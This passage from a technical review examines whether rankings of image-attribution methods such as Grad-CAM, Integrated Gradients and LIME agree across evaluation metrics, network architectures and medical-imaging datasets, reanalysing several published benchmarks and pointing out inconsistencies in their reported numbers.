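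The same paper proposes ROAD (Remove and Debias). It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, so that the network can't easily detect which pixels were missing. It then tests the original network without retraining. The amount of noise needs careful tuning. Klein and colleagues used 0.1 for images but 2.5, 4 and 50 for three sets of medical scans. They report that with the wrong amount, the network's answers can be all correct or all wrong, which makes the methods impossible to compare.

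Both repairs seem to favour blurry maps. The 2021 paper ran ROAR on small photographs and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed their maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing a solid block destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels, whose neighbours still show what was there.

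LATEC's results fit this. On images, the top six of 17 methods under ROAD were Grad-CAM, its two variants and the three attention methods, all of which produce coarse maps. These methods might be more faithful, but a bias towards blur would produce the same ranking. ROAD's rankings also correlated negatively with those from plain pixel removal, so the choice between the two metrics strongly affects which methods rank highest.

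Removing single pixels is poorly suited to testing coarse maps, which are not designed to distinguish neighboring pixels. *NObSP* (2026) therefore removes whole regions to test these maps, and reports several metrics along with the bias of each.

### When the network itself is unstable

If a little noise in a picture changes a network's answer from "cat" to "dog", the network is responding to the picture differently, so a faithful explanation should change too. Max-Sensitivity would give the explanation method a worse score for that change, even though the network caused it.

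Kiourti and colleagues show how easily this happens. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led their network to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and at 0.06 the share rose to 85%. They propose to compare explanations only between inputs that the network itself treats alike. An input x̃ counts as similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

and the robustness score is the average distance ‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖ over such inputs. A generative network, trained afresh for every test image, produces them. This takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

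To test the idea, they trained two networks of the same design on each of three datasets, one properly and one for only one or two passes through the data. On handwritten digits, the two networks reached 99% and 69% accuracy. The usual sensitivity score ranked the methods differently on the two networks. Integrated Gradients was last on the well-trained network for small photographs and fourth on the badly trained one. On the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation, a variant of saliency that passes only positive gradients backwards, fell from third to last. The new score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset.

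This supports the view that the old score partly measures the network, but it doesn't prove that the new score measures the quality of the method. The distance between two maps grows with the size of the values in them, so unless the maps are first put on a common scale, methods that usually produce small values will look robust on any network. The experiment also varied only the amount of training, so it doesn't show whether the order would hold on another architecture.

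The robustness and faithfulness rankings also differed. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input, ranked second in robustness by the new score but had the lowest Faithfulness Correlation.

### Twenty metrics on the same explanations

LATEC covers images (everyday photographs, retinal scans and aerial views), volumes (3D medical scans) and point clouds (sets of points that trace the surface of a face or object). It uses three datasets for each kind of data, and two convolutional networks and a transformer for each dataset. Of its 17 explanation methods, three are attention methods that run only on the transformers, and three are Grad-CAM methods that it doesn't use on point clouds. This gives 378 combinations of method, network and dataset, or 7,560 when each is paired with each of the 20 metrics. LATEC computes each metric on 50 inputs per combination. Eleven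 metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity. LATEC doesn't measure localization because that needs human-drawn boxes.

Klein and colleagues tested whether the eleven faithfulness metrics agree better than chance. Metrics that measure the same thing should give a method similar ranks, so the team compared the spread of a method's ranks with the spread expected if the ranks were random. They counted how often the real spread was significantly smaller, using Levene's test at a 10% significance level.

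On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods:

- Kernel SHAP, a relative of LIME that estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features
- Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs
- DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on several reference inputs

For occlusion, gradient×input, DeepLIFT (the version with a single reference) and Score-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM without gradients), the metrics agreed in only about 27% of cases. This figure overstates how much most of them agreed, because three of the 20 metrics measure complexity and almost always agreed with each other. If those three always agreed, the other 17 agreed in about 14% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. For occlusion, the faithfulness metrics never agreed significantly. With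 so few metrics, a non-significant result is weak evidence of disagreement, because the test can miss moderate agreement. Metrics can also agree that a method is poor, as most faithfulness metrics did for Kernel SHAP on images.

The faithfulness metrics disagreed about equally on every architecture and dataset. On the medical volumes, the standard deviation of their ranks averaged 3.1 and 3.4 on the two convolutional networks and 3.6 on the transformer. Random ranks would give about 4.0 for the 14 methods on a convolutional network and 4.9 for the 17 on a transformer, so the transformer's slightly higher average may only reflect its larger number of methods. Across the three datasets, the average ranged from 3.2 to 3.6. Switching to another network or dataset is therefore unlikely to make the metrics agree.

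The explanation method made more difference, partly because some metrics resemble some methods. Occlusion, which hides square patches, ranked third of 17 on images under Region Perturbation, a metric that also hides square patches. It ranked 16th under Pixel Flipping and 15th under Deletion, which remove pixels in much finer steps. An attention method that weights attention by relevance ranked first under ROAD but 16th under a metric that removes whole segments of the image. Among the robustness metrics, Integrated Gradients ranked first under Max-Sensitivity but 11th or 12th under three "relative stability" metrics, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal activations.

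Smaller studies also find that metrics disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the best method by one metric was often the worst by another. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations of a network's uncertainty instead of its predictions. Two metrics for the same property, whether added uncertainty shows up in the explanation, had a correlation near zero on both datasets.

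### Turning disagreeing scores into a ranking

The usual way to combine metrics is to rescale the scores and average them, which lets a few extreme values dominate. For each metric, Klein and colleagues instead take a method's median score on every combination of network and dataset, average these medians within one kind of data, and then rank the methods. They report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across metrics, so that readers can see whether a method with a middling average ranks first on some metrics and last on others.

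The table shows selected faithfulness ranks by kind of data, with the convolutional networks before the slash and the transformer after it. Half ranks indicate ties. The rankings for images and for volumes each include 14 methods for the convolutional networks and 17 for the transformer. The rankings for point clouds include 11 and 14, respectively.

| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
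| Expected Gradients | 1 / 1 | 5.5 / 1 | 11 / 7 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 / 3 | 4 / 6.5 | 9 / 8.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 / 6.5 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 6 |
| Gradient×input | 10 / 9.5 | 2.5 / 3 | 5 / 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 / 9.5 | 14 / 16.5 | not tested |
| Occlusion | 8.5 / 13 | 5.5 / 9 | 9 / 11.5 |
| Saliency | 11.5 / 11.5 | 11 / 11 | 9 / 8.5 |
| LIME | 14 / 16.5 | 9.5 / 15 | 2.5 / 2 |

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point because it ranks consistently high for faithfulness and robustness. It does so on images and volumes, but on point clouds it came last of 11 for faithfulness on the convolutional networks and tenth for robustness. Its high robustness on images also depends heavily on the choice of metrics. It ranks first on all three relative stability metrics, which rank methods almost identically, but sixth, seventh and ninth on the other three. Ranking methods separately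 on each metric removes differences of scale, but it still gives each near-duplicate metric full weight.

LIME ranked last on images but near the top on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the higher dimension of images and the difficulty of dividing them into suitable patches. Their settings may also have contributed, because LIME had to estimate weights for roughly 200 patches from only ten altered copies of each image, whereas Aksoy used 1,000 copies. But LIME ranked high on point clouds with ten copies too, so the small number of copies can't fully explain its low rank on images.

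Within one kind of data, most methods kept similar ranks across datasets and architectures. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family. For robustness on images, LRP and Grad-CAM tied for the top ranks on the convolutional networks, but on the transformers LRP came 14th of 17 and Grad-CAM tied for 12th. LATEC had to use different LRP propagation rules for the two types of network.

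## Do rankings of explanation methods carry over between image architectures?

LATEC averages each method's scores over several networks before ranking the methods, which can hide differences in rank between networks. Comparing networks in pairs shows these differences directly. Duan, Li and colleagues did this for convolutional networks in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), using a benchmark called Meta-Rank.

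### Convolutional networks alone

Meta-Rank compares eight methods: saliency, gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. It uses six convolutional networks and four datasets of everyday photographs, food, places and satellite images. Duan and colleagues tested 13 pairs of network and dataset, each once with the most relevant pixels removed first and once with the least relevant removed first. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the methods.

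They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation and counted values above 0.8 as strong. They had every combination of three of the networks and three of the datasets, so they could change the network or the dataset while keeping the other fixed.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The order of removal | 9 | 0 |

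The only two strong correlations between networks were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on food photographs. When the most relevant pixels of everyday photographs were removed first, LRP ranked last on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. On VGG-19, Guided Backpropagation did very well with everyday photographs but ranked third from last with food photographs.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because 0.8 is a strict threshold for rankings of eight methods. If one method drops from first place to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Two random rankings of eight methods reach 0.64 or higher only about one time in twenty, so some of the comparisons below the threshold may still show real agreement.

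Rankings within a single training run were much more stable. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at four points while it trained on satellite images, and the final ranking was almost the same as those from halfway and three quarters of the way through. The evaluation itself therefore adds little noise. But snapshots of one run share their starting weights and much of their training, so they don't show how much retraining from a different seed would change the ranking. Seed differences could account for some of the disagreement between networks.

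ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, was designed to make the two orders of removal agree. Duan and colleagues tested it with both orders on ResNet-18 with satellite images and on Inception-v4 with food images, giving four cases. None of the six correlations between these cases was strong. The test is small, and four of the six comparisons change both the network and the dataset.

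To get one ranking out of 26, Meta-Rank computes a combined score κ for each method. If P is the share of test cases in which method p outranks method q, the scores should satisfy

κ(p) − κ(q) = log( P / (1 − P) )

Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknown scores, so the scores can usually satisfy them only approximately. Gradient×input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Saliency scored −0.05, and deconvolution came last with −3.97. Converted back into probabilities, these scores imply that gradient×input beats saliency in about 91% of cases but Integrated Gradients in only 56%. The scores summarize how often methods win in this collection of cases and don't predict which one will win on a user's own network.

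Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because most attribution methods were made for convolutional networks and don't apply to transformers directly.

### Eight backbones under one protocol

Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked 13 explanation methods on eight trained image networks, or backbones: ResNet-50 and seven transformers with different kinds of attention. Every backbone received the same 1,000 photographs at the same size, and each explanation was for the label that the backbone itself predicted. Before scoring, the software converted all attributions to absolute values and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The rankings include only the 11 methods that work on all eight backbones.

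For localization, the correlation between two backbones' rankings of explanation methods averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.00 ± 0.06 for shuffled rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

The next table shows two of the methods. VarGrad adds noise to the photograph many times and measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies. "Box" is the Pointing Game, and "Mask" is its energy-based form, which uses the object's exact outline instead of the box.

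| Backbone | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | attention within small windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | attention to a shrunken copy of the map | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
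| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution mixed with attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random map | | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM scores at least 0.84 on six backbones but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below the 0.61 that a random point scores. A random point scores this high because the boxes cover 59% of the average photograph. A perfect score of 1.00 therefore shows only that the brightest point was always inside a large box, which is usually in the middle of the picture.

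With exact masks, Grad-CAM's perfect scores drop to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method puts more than 60% of its attribution on the object. The ranking also changes, with VarGrad matching or beating Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones. Nishankar and colleagues treat the mask score as more trustworthy, but they computed it for only six methods, all based on gradients or feature maps.

### How well rankings transfer under other metrics

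Nishankar and colleagues give the average correlation only for localization. Their significance tests contain the same information for the other metrics. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each backbone and asks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. With k methods and N backbones, its test statistic and the average rank correlation ρ̄ are tied together:

χ² = (k − 1) × (1 + (N − 1) ρ̄)

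The statistic for the Pointing Game is 34.6, which gives the published ρ̄ of 0.35 with k = 11 and N = 8. The statistics for the other four metrics convert to ρ̄ in the same way.

| Metric | Friedman χ² | Average correlation between backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 36.8 | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 22.9 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 8.6 | −0.02 |

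Sparseness rankings transfer best, but sparseness depends heavily on whether a method works with single pixels or large patches, which doesn't change between networks. Sparseness describes a map's style and is a poor guide to its quality. Rankings on the two faithfulness metrics, which are meant to measure whether an explanation is right, transfer worst.

Agreement between robustness rankings also depends heavily on which two backbones are compared. The Max-Sensitivity ranking of explanation methods on ResNet-50 correlates at 0.95 with the ranking on MobileViT and 0.93 with that on PVT-v2, but at −0.14 with that on ViT-B/16.

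For Faithfulness Correlation, the Friedman test gave p = 0.57. This test only detects differences that repeat across backbones, so the result is compatible both with all methods being equally good and with real differences whose order changes from one backbone to the next. The spread of the individual scores favours the simpler explanation that they are random noise. Each score is a correlation over 20 random removals, and a correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The published scores vary between photographs by 0.22 to 0.25.

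Two settings probably contribute to this. Each removal affects less than half a percent of the pixels, as in LATEC. Converting attributions to absolute values also gives a pixel that lowers the label's score the same attribution as one that raises it, although removing them has opposite effects on the output. Nishankar and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the settings they used.

### Two methods cause most of the disagreement

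The average of 0.35 combines agreement within two groups of backbones and almost no correlation between them, as calculated from the published localization scores. Rankings correlate at 0.63 on average among the six backbones without linear attention, and at 0.67 between the two EfficientViTs. Across the two groups, the average correlation is −0.02.

Most of this disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which rank near the top on most of the six and at the bottom on both EfficientViTs. Without these two methods, the correlation between the groups rises from −0.02 to 0.53, and the average correlation over all pairs rises from 0.35 to 0.60. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87.

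| Pairs of backbones | All 11 methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 pairs | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| The six without linear attention | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Between these six and the EfficientViTs | −0.02 | 0.53 |

In Nishankar and colleagues' data, the order of nine methods carries over moderately well across architectures, but two popular methods fail badly on some designs. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that rankings do not transfer. The failures are still worrying for someone choosing a method, because Grad-CAM, one of the two, is a common choice and ranks first or ties for first on five of the eight backbones. The problem is easier to study, though, because researchers can look for the cause in two methods instead of eleven.

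### Why methods fail on particular backbones

**Grad-CAM and linear attention.** In ordinary attention, each position in the image gives every other position a weight that depends exponentially on how well the two match. The exponential lets a position draw almost entirely on a few others. Linear attention replaces it with a simpler product, so that the output at position i becomes

outputᵢ = φ(qᵢ) Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼ / ( φ(qᵢ) Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) )

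Here q, k and v are three lists of numbers that the network computes for each position, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. The sums over j are the same for every i, so the network computes them once and reuses them for every position. This saves time on large images, but makes it harder for the output at one position to depend mainly on a few others.

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the values in the last feature map vary across the image. On EfficientViT, the values varied by 29% of their average, compared with 56% on Swin. The researchers argue that linear attention gives every position information from the whole image, which makes the features more uniform and causes Grad-CAM to peak in the wrong place.

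The flatness was measured on only 20 photographs and compared with only one other backbone, and the rest is conjecture. Access to the whole image can't fully explain the flatness, because every position in ViT-B/16 has that access too, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there. The shared summary is a more specific candidate. Training the same network once with linear and once with ordinary attention could test it.

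Flat features don't always produce a flat heatmap, because Grad-CAM adds some feature maps and subtracts others, ReLU removes negative values, and rescaling stretches the rest to the range from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM's maps on the two EfficientViTs were its most concentrated, with a sparseness of 0.75, compared with 0.34 to 0.71 on the other models.

**Grad-CAM++ and global attention.** Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole feature map. Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own weight,

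α = D₂ / (2D₂ + S × D₃)

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the label's score with respect to that cell, and S is the sum of the feature map's values. If D₂ = 1 and S × D₃ = 0, the weight is ½. If S × D₃ is −1.9, the weight is 10. At −1.99 it is 100, and at −2.01 it is −100. Near this point, a tiny change in the photograph can turn the heatmap upside down.

According to Nishankar and colleagues, the formula behaves well when the label's score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, as in ResNet-50. In ViT-B/16, the score depends on the patches through attention. The researchers argue that attention between all patches makes the third-derivative term vary in sign and push the denominator towards zero.

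The measurements fit this account. On ViT-B/16, Max-Sensitivity was 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM. On MaxViT, the scores were 1.7 and 0.3, respectively. The two methods had nearly identical scores on Swin and PVT-v2, where attention is more restricted. The team's rerun on 100 photographs showed the same pattern. Max-Sensitivity reached 523 for one photograph on ViT-B/16. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 photographs.

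However, nobody measured the denominator. Nishankar and colleagues also say that the sum has fewer terms under windowed attention, but this doesn't follow from the formula, because S adds up the feature map over all cells whatever kind of attention the network uses. The instability is real and depends on the backbone, but their explanation for it is still a plausible guess.

VarGrad's Max-Sensitivity was 0.86 on PVT-v2 and 73.5 on Swin. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that the noise VarGrad adds disturbs Swin most at the hard edges between its windows. A few extreme photographs also dominate the average.

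Two of the 13 methods can't be compared across all the backbones because they aren't defined for some of them. Attention rollout needs a class token, which only ViT-B/16 has. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, has propagation rules for ordinary attention but not for windowed, shrunken or linear attention. Its software would use generic rules for these, so Nishankar and colleagues report it only for ViT-B/16. Captum's own version of LRP rejected at least one component in every family of backbones.

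Giving each architecture its own methods avoids these gaps but makes the rankings impossible to compare. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps with records of where people looked. It uses three Grad-CAM-like methods for ResNet-50, a version of LRP for a vision transformer and MambaLRP for Vision Mamba. If the Mamba heatmaps match human gaze less well, the cause could be either the network or MambaLRP.

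**Batch normalization.** Rao and colleagues found that blurring the maps from gradient×input greatly improved their localization on VGG19 but not on ResNets. One difference is that ResNets use batch normalization, which centres the signals around zero and so scrambles their signs. When the team repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalization, the improvement disappeared. This is the only cause in this section that researchers tested by changing a single component of a network and measuring the effect on a method's performance.

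### Stability when the prediction stays the same

In a fourth study, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) report far more agreement. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, a close relative of Expected Gradients, on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, using three datasets with about 70,000 images in total. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to each image, and compared explanations only if the predicted label stayed the same. Like the filter used by Kiourti and colleagues, this separates fragile explanations from cases where the network changed its prediction.

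Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's stability score averages three comparisons of the maps before and after the change: the similarity of their visual structure, the rank correlation of all values, and the overlap of the 100 highest values. Grad-CAM scored highest in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. On each dataset, the average order from most to least stable was Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, and LIME. The gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.21, while switching networks changed a method's score by at most 0.09. They conclude that stability depends mainly on the method.

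Several features of the study weaken this conclusion. For example, it compares the maps pixel by pixel, even after rotating the image. An explanation that correctly follows the object to its new position therefore loses more points than a coarse blob near the centre, which favours Grad-CAM on every network.

The layer to which Grad-CAM is applied may also matter. On ViT-B/16, the study uses "the final transformer encoder block". Nishankar and colleagues point out that the patches leaving this block receive no gradient, because the label depends only on the class token, so they used the signal entering the block instead. A map computed from the outgoing patches would be very stable but carry no information.

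Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. The filter reportedly kept an average of 63% of ImageNet pairs across the five kinds of change, but the average would be only 41% even if each kind had kept its highest reported share on any dataset. Grad-CAM's average score on ImageNet is reported as 0.72, which is below the lowest score reported for any of the four networks, 0.79. Shifting the image preserved the label in only 0.1% of cases, so the results come mostly from rotation and noise.

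The study's ranking of the four methods might still be correct. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT doesn't contradict it, because the study included no networks with linear attention.

### Could size or sampling explain the differences?

The backbones Nishankar and colleagues tested range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Size does affect explanations, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth found in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They compared ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and attribution quality fell as depth increased. A wider ResNet-50 also scored lower for most methods. Removing batch normalization raised the score for every method they examined.

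Size alone probably doesn't explain Grad-CAM's failure. Grad-CAM did worse on the larger EfficientViT (24 million parameters) than on the smaller one (9 million), but it scored 0.93 and 1.00 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, which are several times larger than both. The backbones also differ in training recipe, which was not controlled for.

The main run used a single random seed, which matters for VarGrad, SmoothGrad and other methods that use random noise or masks. It also matters for Max-Sensitivity, which was computed from only three random changes per photograph. It hardly matters for the localization of Grad-CAM, which involves no randomness.

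Another problem is that the scores on PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 may come from 50 photographs rather than 1,000. All 33 Pointing Game scores of the eleven methods on these networks are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 photographs. With 1,000, about half of the rounded scores should end in an odd digit. The Faithfulness Correlation averages also fit 50 photographs better. If the individual scores are noise, the averages should scatter by about 0.007 with 1,000 photographs and 0.033 with 50, and the observed scatter is 0.031. A shared random seed might explain this scatter, but it would not explain why no Pointing Game score ends in an odd digit.

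The paper reports using 1,000 photographs for every score, so this remains a suspicion that the raw results could settle. If it is correct, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. Nine of the eleven methods score between 0.88 and 0.92 on MobileViT, so their order there would mean very little. Random variation lowers the correlation between backbones, so the true agreement could be higher than 0.35. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large for sampling error to explain, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

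### How much of the failure belongs to the metric?

For the six methods scored with both boxes and exact masks, the correlation between rankings on the six backbones without linear attention rises from 0.57 with boxes to 0.79 with masks. Part of the apparent disagreement between these backbones therefore comes from the box metric, which gives many methods nearly the same high score. Rankings on the EfficientViTs still differ from those on the other backbones under masks, with an average correlation of −0.19 between the two groups.

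That break might not be an error in Grad-CAM if EfficientViT recognised objects by their background. Occlusion, which measures changes in the output directly, makes this unlikely. Its brightest point fell inside the box in 96% of photographs on EfficientViT-B1 and 88% on B2, so the networks rely on the objects and Grad-CAM fails to highlight them.

Grad-CAM may have done poorly because of how the benchmark applied it rather than because of the method itself. Nishankar and colleagues used the last feature map on each EfficientViT and did not try earlier layers. Grad-CAM also does better on one of their faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, which hides pixels in groups and checks whether the output falls most for the groups with the highest attributions. It ranks third of eleven methods on both EfficientViTs by this metric, but tenth on one and last on the other in the Pointing Game.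 The differences between methods on Faithfulness Estimate were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so this is weak evidence in Grad-CAM's favour. Grad-CAM also did poorly on robustness, with the second-worst Max-Sensitivity of the eleven methods on both networks.

Hesse and colleagues designed a faithfulness score for comparing networks. They divide a photograph into 16 patches, remove one patch at a time and record how far the network's score for the label drops. An explanation's score is the Spearman correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. This correlation uses only ranks, so the overall size of a network's outputs doesn't affect it. To make photographs with missing patches less unfamiliar to the networks, they first train each network further on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing. The explanation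 method being tested doesn't choose these patches, so their shape can't reveal the label as it can in ROAR.

The rankings barely changed with the seed (correlations of at least 0.996) or the reference image (at least 0.96). However, like occlusion, the score removes one patch at a time, so it misses features that can substitute for each other, such as two wheels on the same car.

By this score, explanation quality differed sharply between networks and was highest on VGG-16 and lowest on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues still describe the rankings of methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 as "fairly stable", which they show in a plot without giving a correlation. The best method did change, however. Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to be best on networks with high scores, and Integrated Gradients with a random reference image tended to be best on networks with low scores.

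The results of Hesse and colleagues conflict less with those of Nishankar and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. In Nishankar and colleagues' localization scores, the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is 0.48, or 0.65 without the two Grad-CAM methods. Their benchmark also scores absolute values, while Hesse and colleagues found that the better methods scored higher with signs kept, so the two benchmarks partly rank different versions of the same methods. Hesse and colleagues did not test models with linear attention. Running their score on the two EfficientViTs, with Grad-CAM at several layers, would show whether Grad-CAM's maps are unfaithful on these models or only highlight the wrong place by human standards.

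## Do rankings carry over between application fields and kinds of data?

Most of the comparisons so far used ordinary pictures. Duan and colleagues found slightly more agreement between datasets than between networks, but their datasets all contained images, showing everyday objects, food, places and satellite views. These differ from one another much less than a photograph differs from a CT scan, a sentence or a credit record. A new field usually also requires a newly trained network, so when the ranking of methods changes, either the data or the network could be the cause.

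### From photographs to medical scans

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), and CLIP. CLIP's image network is also a transformer, but it learned by matching pictures with captions instead of predicting labels. The images were ImageNet photographs and medical images from ten datasets in five fields.

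The team used six scores: insertion, deletion, infidelity, a sensitivity score like Max-Sensitivity, PIC and AIC. PIC and AIC both start from a blurred image and restore the most relevant regions first. PIC measures the network's confidence, while AIC checks whether its label is correct. For each network and dataset, the team ranked the methods on every score and averaged the six ranks, so the best possible result is 1 and the worst is 11.

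| Network and method | Photographs | CT | Eyes | Microscopy | Skin | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 4.42 | 4.72 | 5.50 | 4.83 |
| ResNet-50, plain gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 6.33 | 3.83 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 2.33 | 4.17 | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| ViT, Grad-CAM | 2.17 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.06 | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| ViT, SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 7.33 | 7.58 | 6.61 | 7.33 | 7.50 |
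| CLIP, Grad-CAM | 6.17 | 4.22 | 4.92 | 4.94 | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| CLIP, SmoothGrad | 2.83 | 7.56 | 5.00 | 5.56 | 6.17 | 7.67 |
| CLIP, occlusion | 5.33 | 4.44 | 4.83 | 4.44 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is the best of the 11 methods on photographs and the worst on CT, while the plain gradient rises from tenth place to a tie for first. SmoothGrad ranks first on eye scans, and Guided Backpropagation ranks first on skin lesions. On ViT, Grad-CAM ranks first in four of the six fields. On CLIP, SmoothGrad ranks first on photographs, and occlusion ranks first in three of the medical fields.

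Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT and CLIP to training, because the two share a backbone design. They suggest that training CLIP to match pictures with captions makes its gradients less informative about labels, which would favour occlusion because it uses no gradients. Training may well matter, but the models also differ in patch size. According to the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the ViT for photographs uses 16-pixel patches and CLIP uses 32-pixel patches. For the medical data, the team also replaced the ViT with a separate model called MedViT.

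### Problems with the published ranks

The supplement's scores for each dataset don't match the summary table. In the supplement, Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 is 4.50 on photographs and 8.11 on CT, compared with 2.67 and 7.78 in the summary table. Both show Grad-CAM ranking worse on CT than on photographs, but they have the same best method for ResNet-50 only on eye scans. On CT, the best method in the supplement is a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranks seventh in the summary table.

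PIC and AIC are defined differently but have identical values in every row of the supplement, so the same number accounts for a third of each average rank. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, that number is 0.500 on all ten medical datasets, with almost no variation between images. Blank heatmaps would produce this pattern. They give no order for restoring the regions, so the whole image would return at once, and the resulting curve would be a straight line from 0 to 1, which has an area of 0.5. Grad-CAM's fall on CT may therefore come from how the team applied it to these networks rather than from the CT scans themselves.

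The robustness scores also include an odd result, a sensitivity of exactly zero for Occlusion on ResNet-50 with photographs. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to Occlusion's deterministic sliding window, but a deterministic method still gives a different map when the image changes. Integrated Gradients is also deterministic, and its sensitivity was 0.35.

Image size is another limit. The standard images in MedMNIST, the medical collection, are 28 by 28 pixels, and the team enlarged small images to 224 by 224. Occlusion's 10-pixel window then spans little more than one original pixel, whereas on a photograph it covers actual detail.

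The team also left out networks whose test AUC (area under the ROC curve) was below 0.80, and explained only correct predictions. This avoids explaining near-random answers, but doctors may most need explanations when a network is wrong. The AUC filter still missed some poor networks. The supplement marks two datasets on which ResNet-50 gave nearly every image the same label.

### Is the field or the network responsible?

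Every method ran on every network in every field, so the rankings in the summary table can be correlated across fields for the same network design, or across networks within the same field. The averages below are Spearman correlations calculated from the published ranks.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Field | ResNet-50 | 0.20 |
| Field | ViT | 0.28 |
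| Field | CLIP | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT | Field | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 to CLIP | Field | 0.32 |
| ViT to CLIP | Field | 0.62 |

Moving to another field changes the ranking of methods about as much as moving from ResNet-50 to a transformer. The rankings for ViT and CLIP are much closer to each other than either is to the ranking for ResNet-50, although ViT and CLIP have different top methods. Part of this agreement is suspicious, because the insertion scores for ViT and CLIP on ultrasound are nearly identical for every method. Without ultrasound, their average correlation is 0.56.

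On ViT, most of the agreement between fields comes from Grad-CAM. Without it, average agreement drops from 0.28 to 0.10, so the order of the other ten methods hardly carries over from one field to another.

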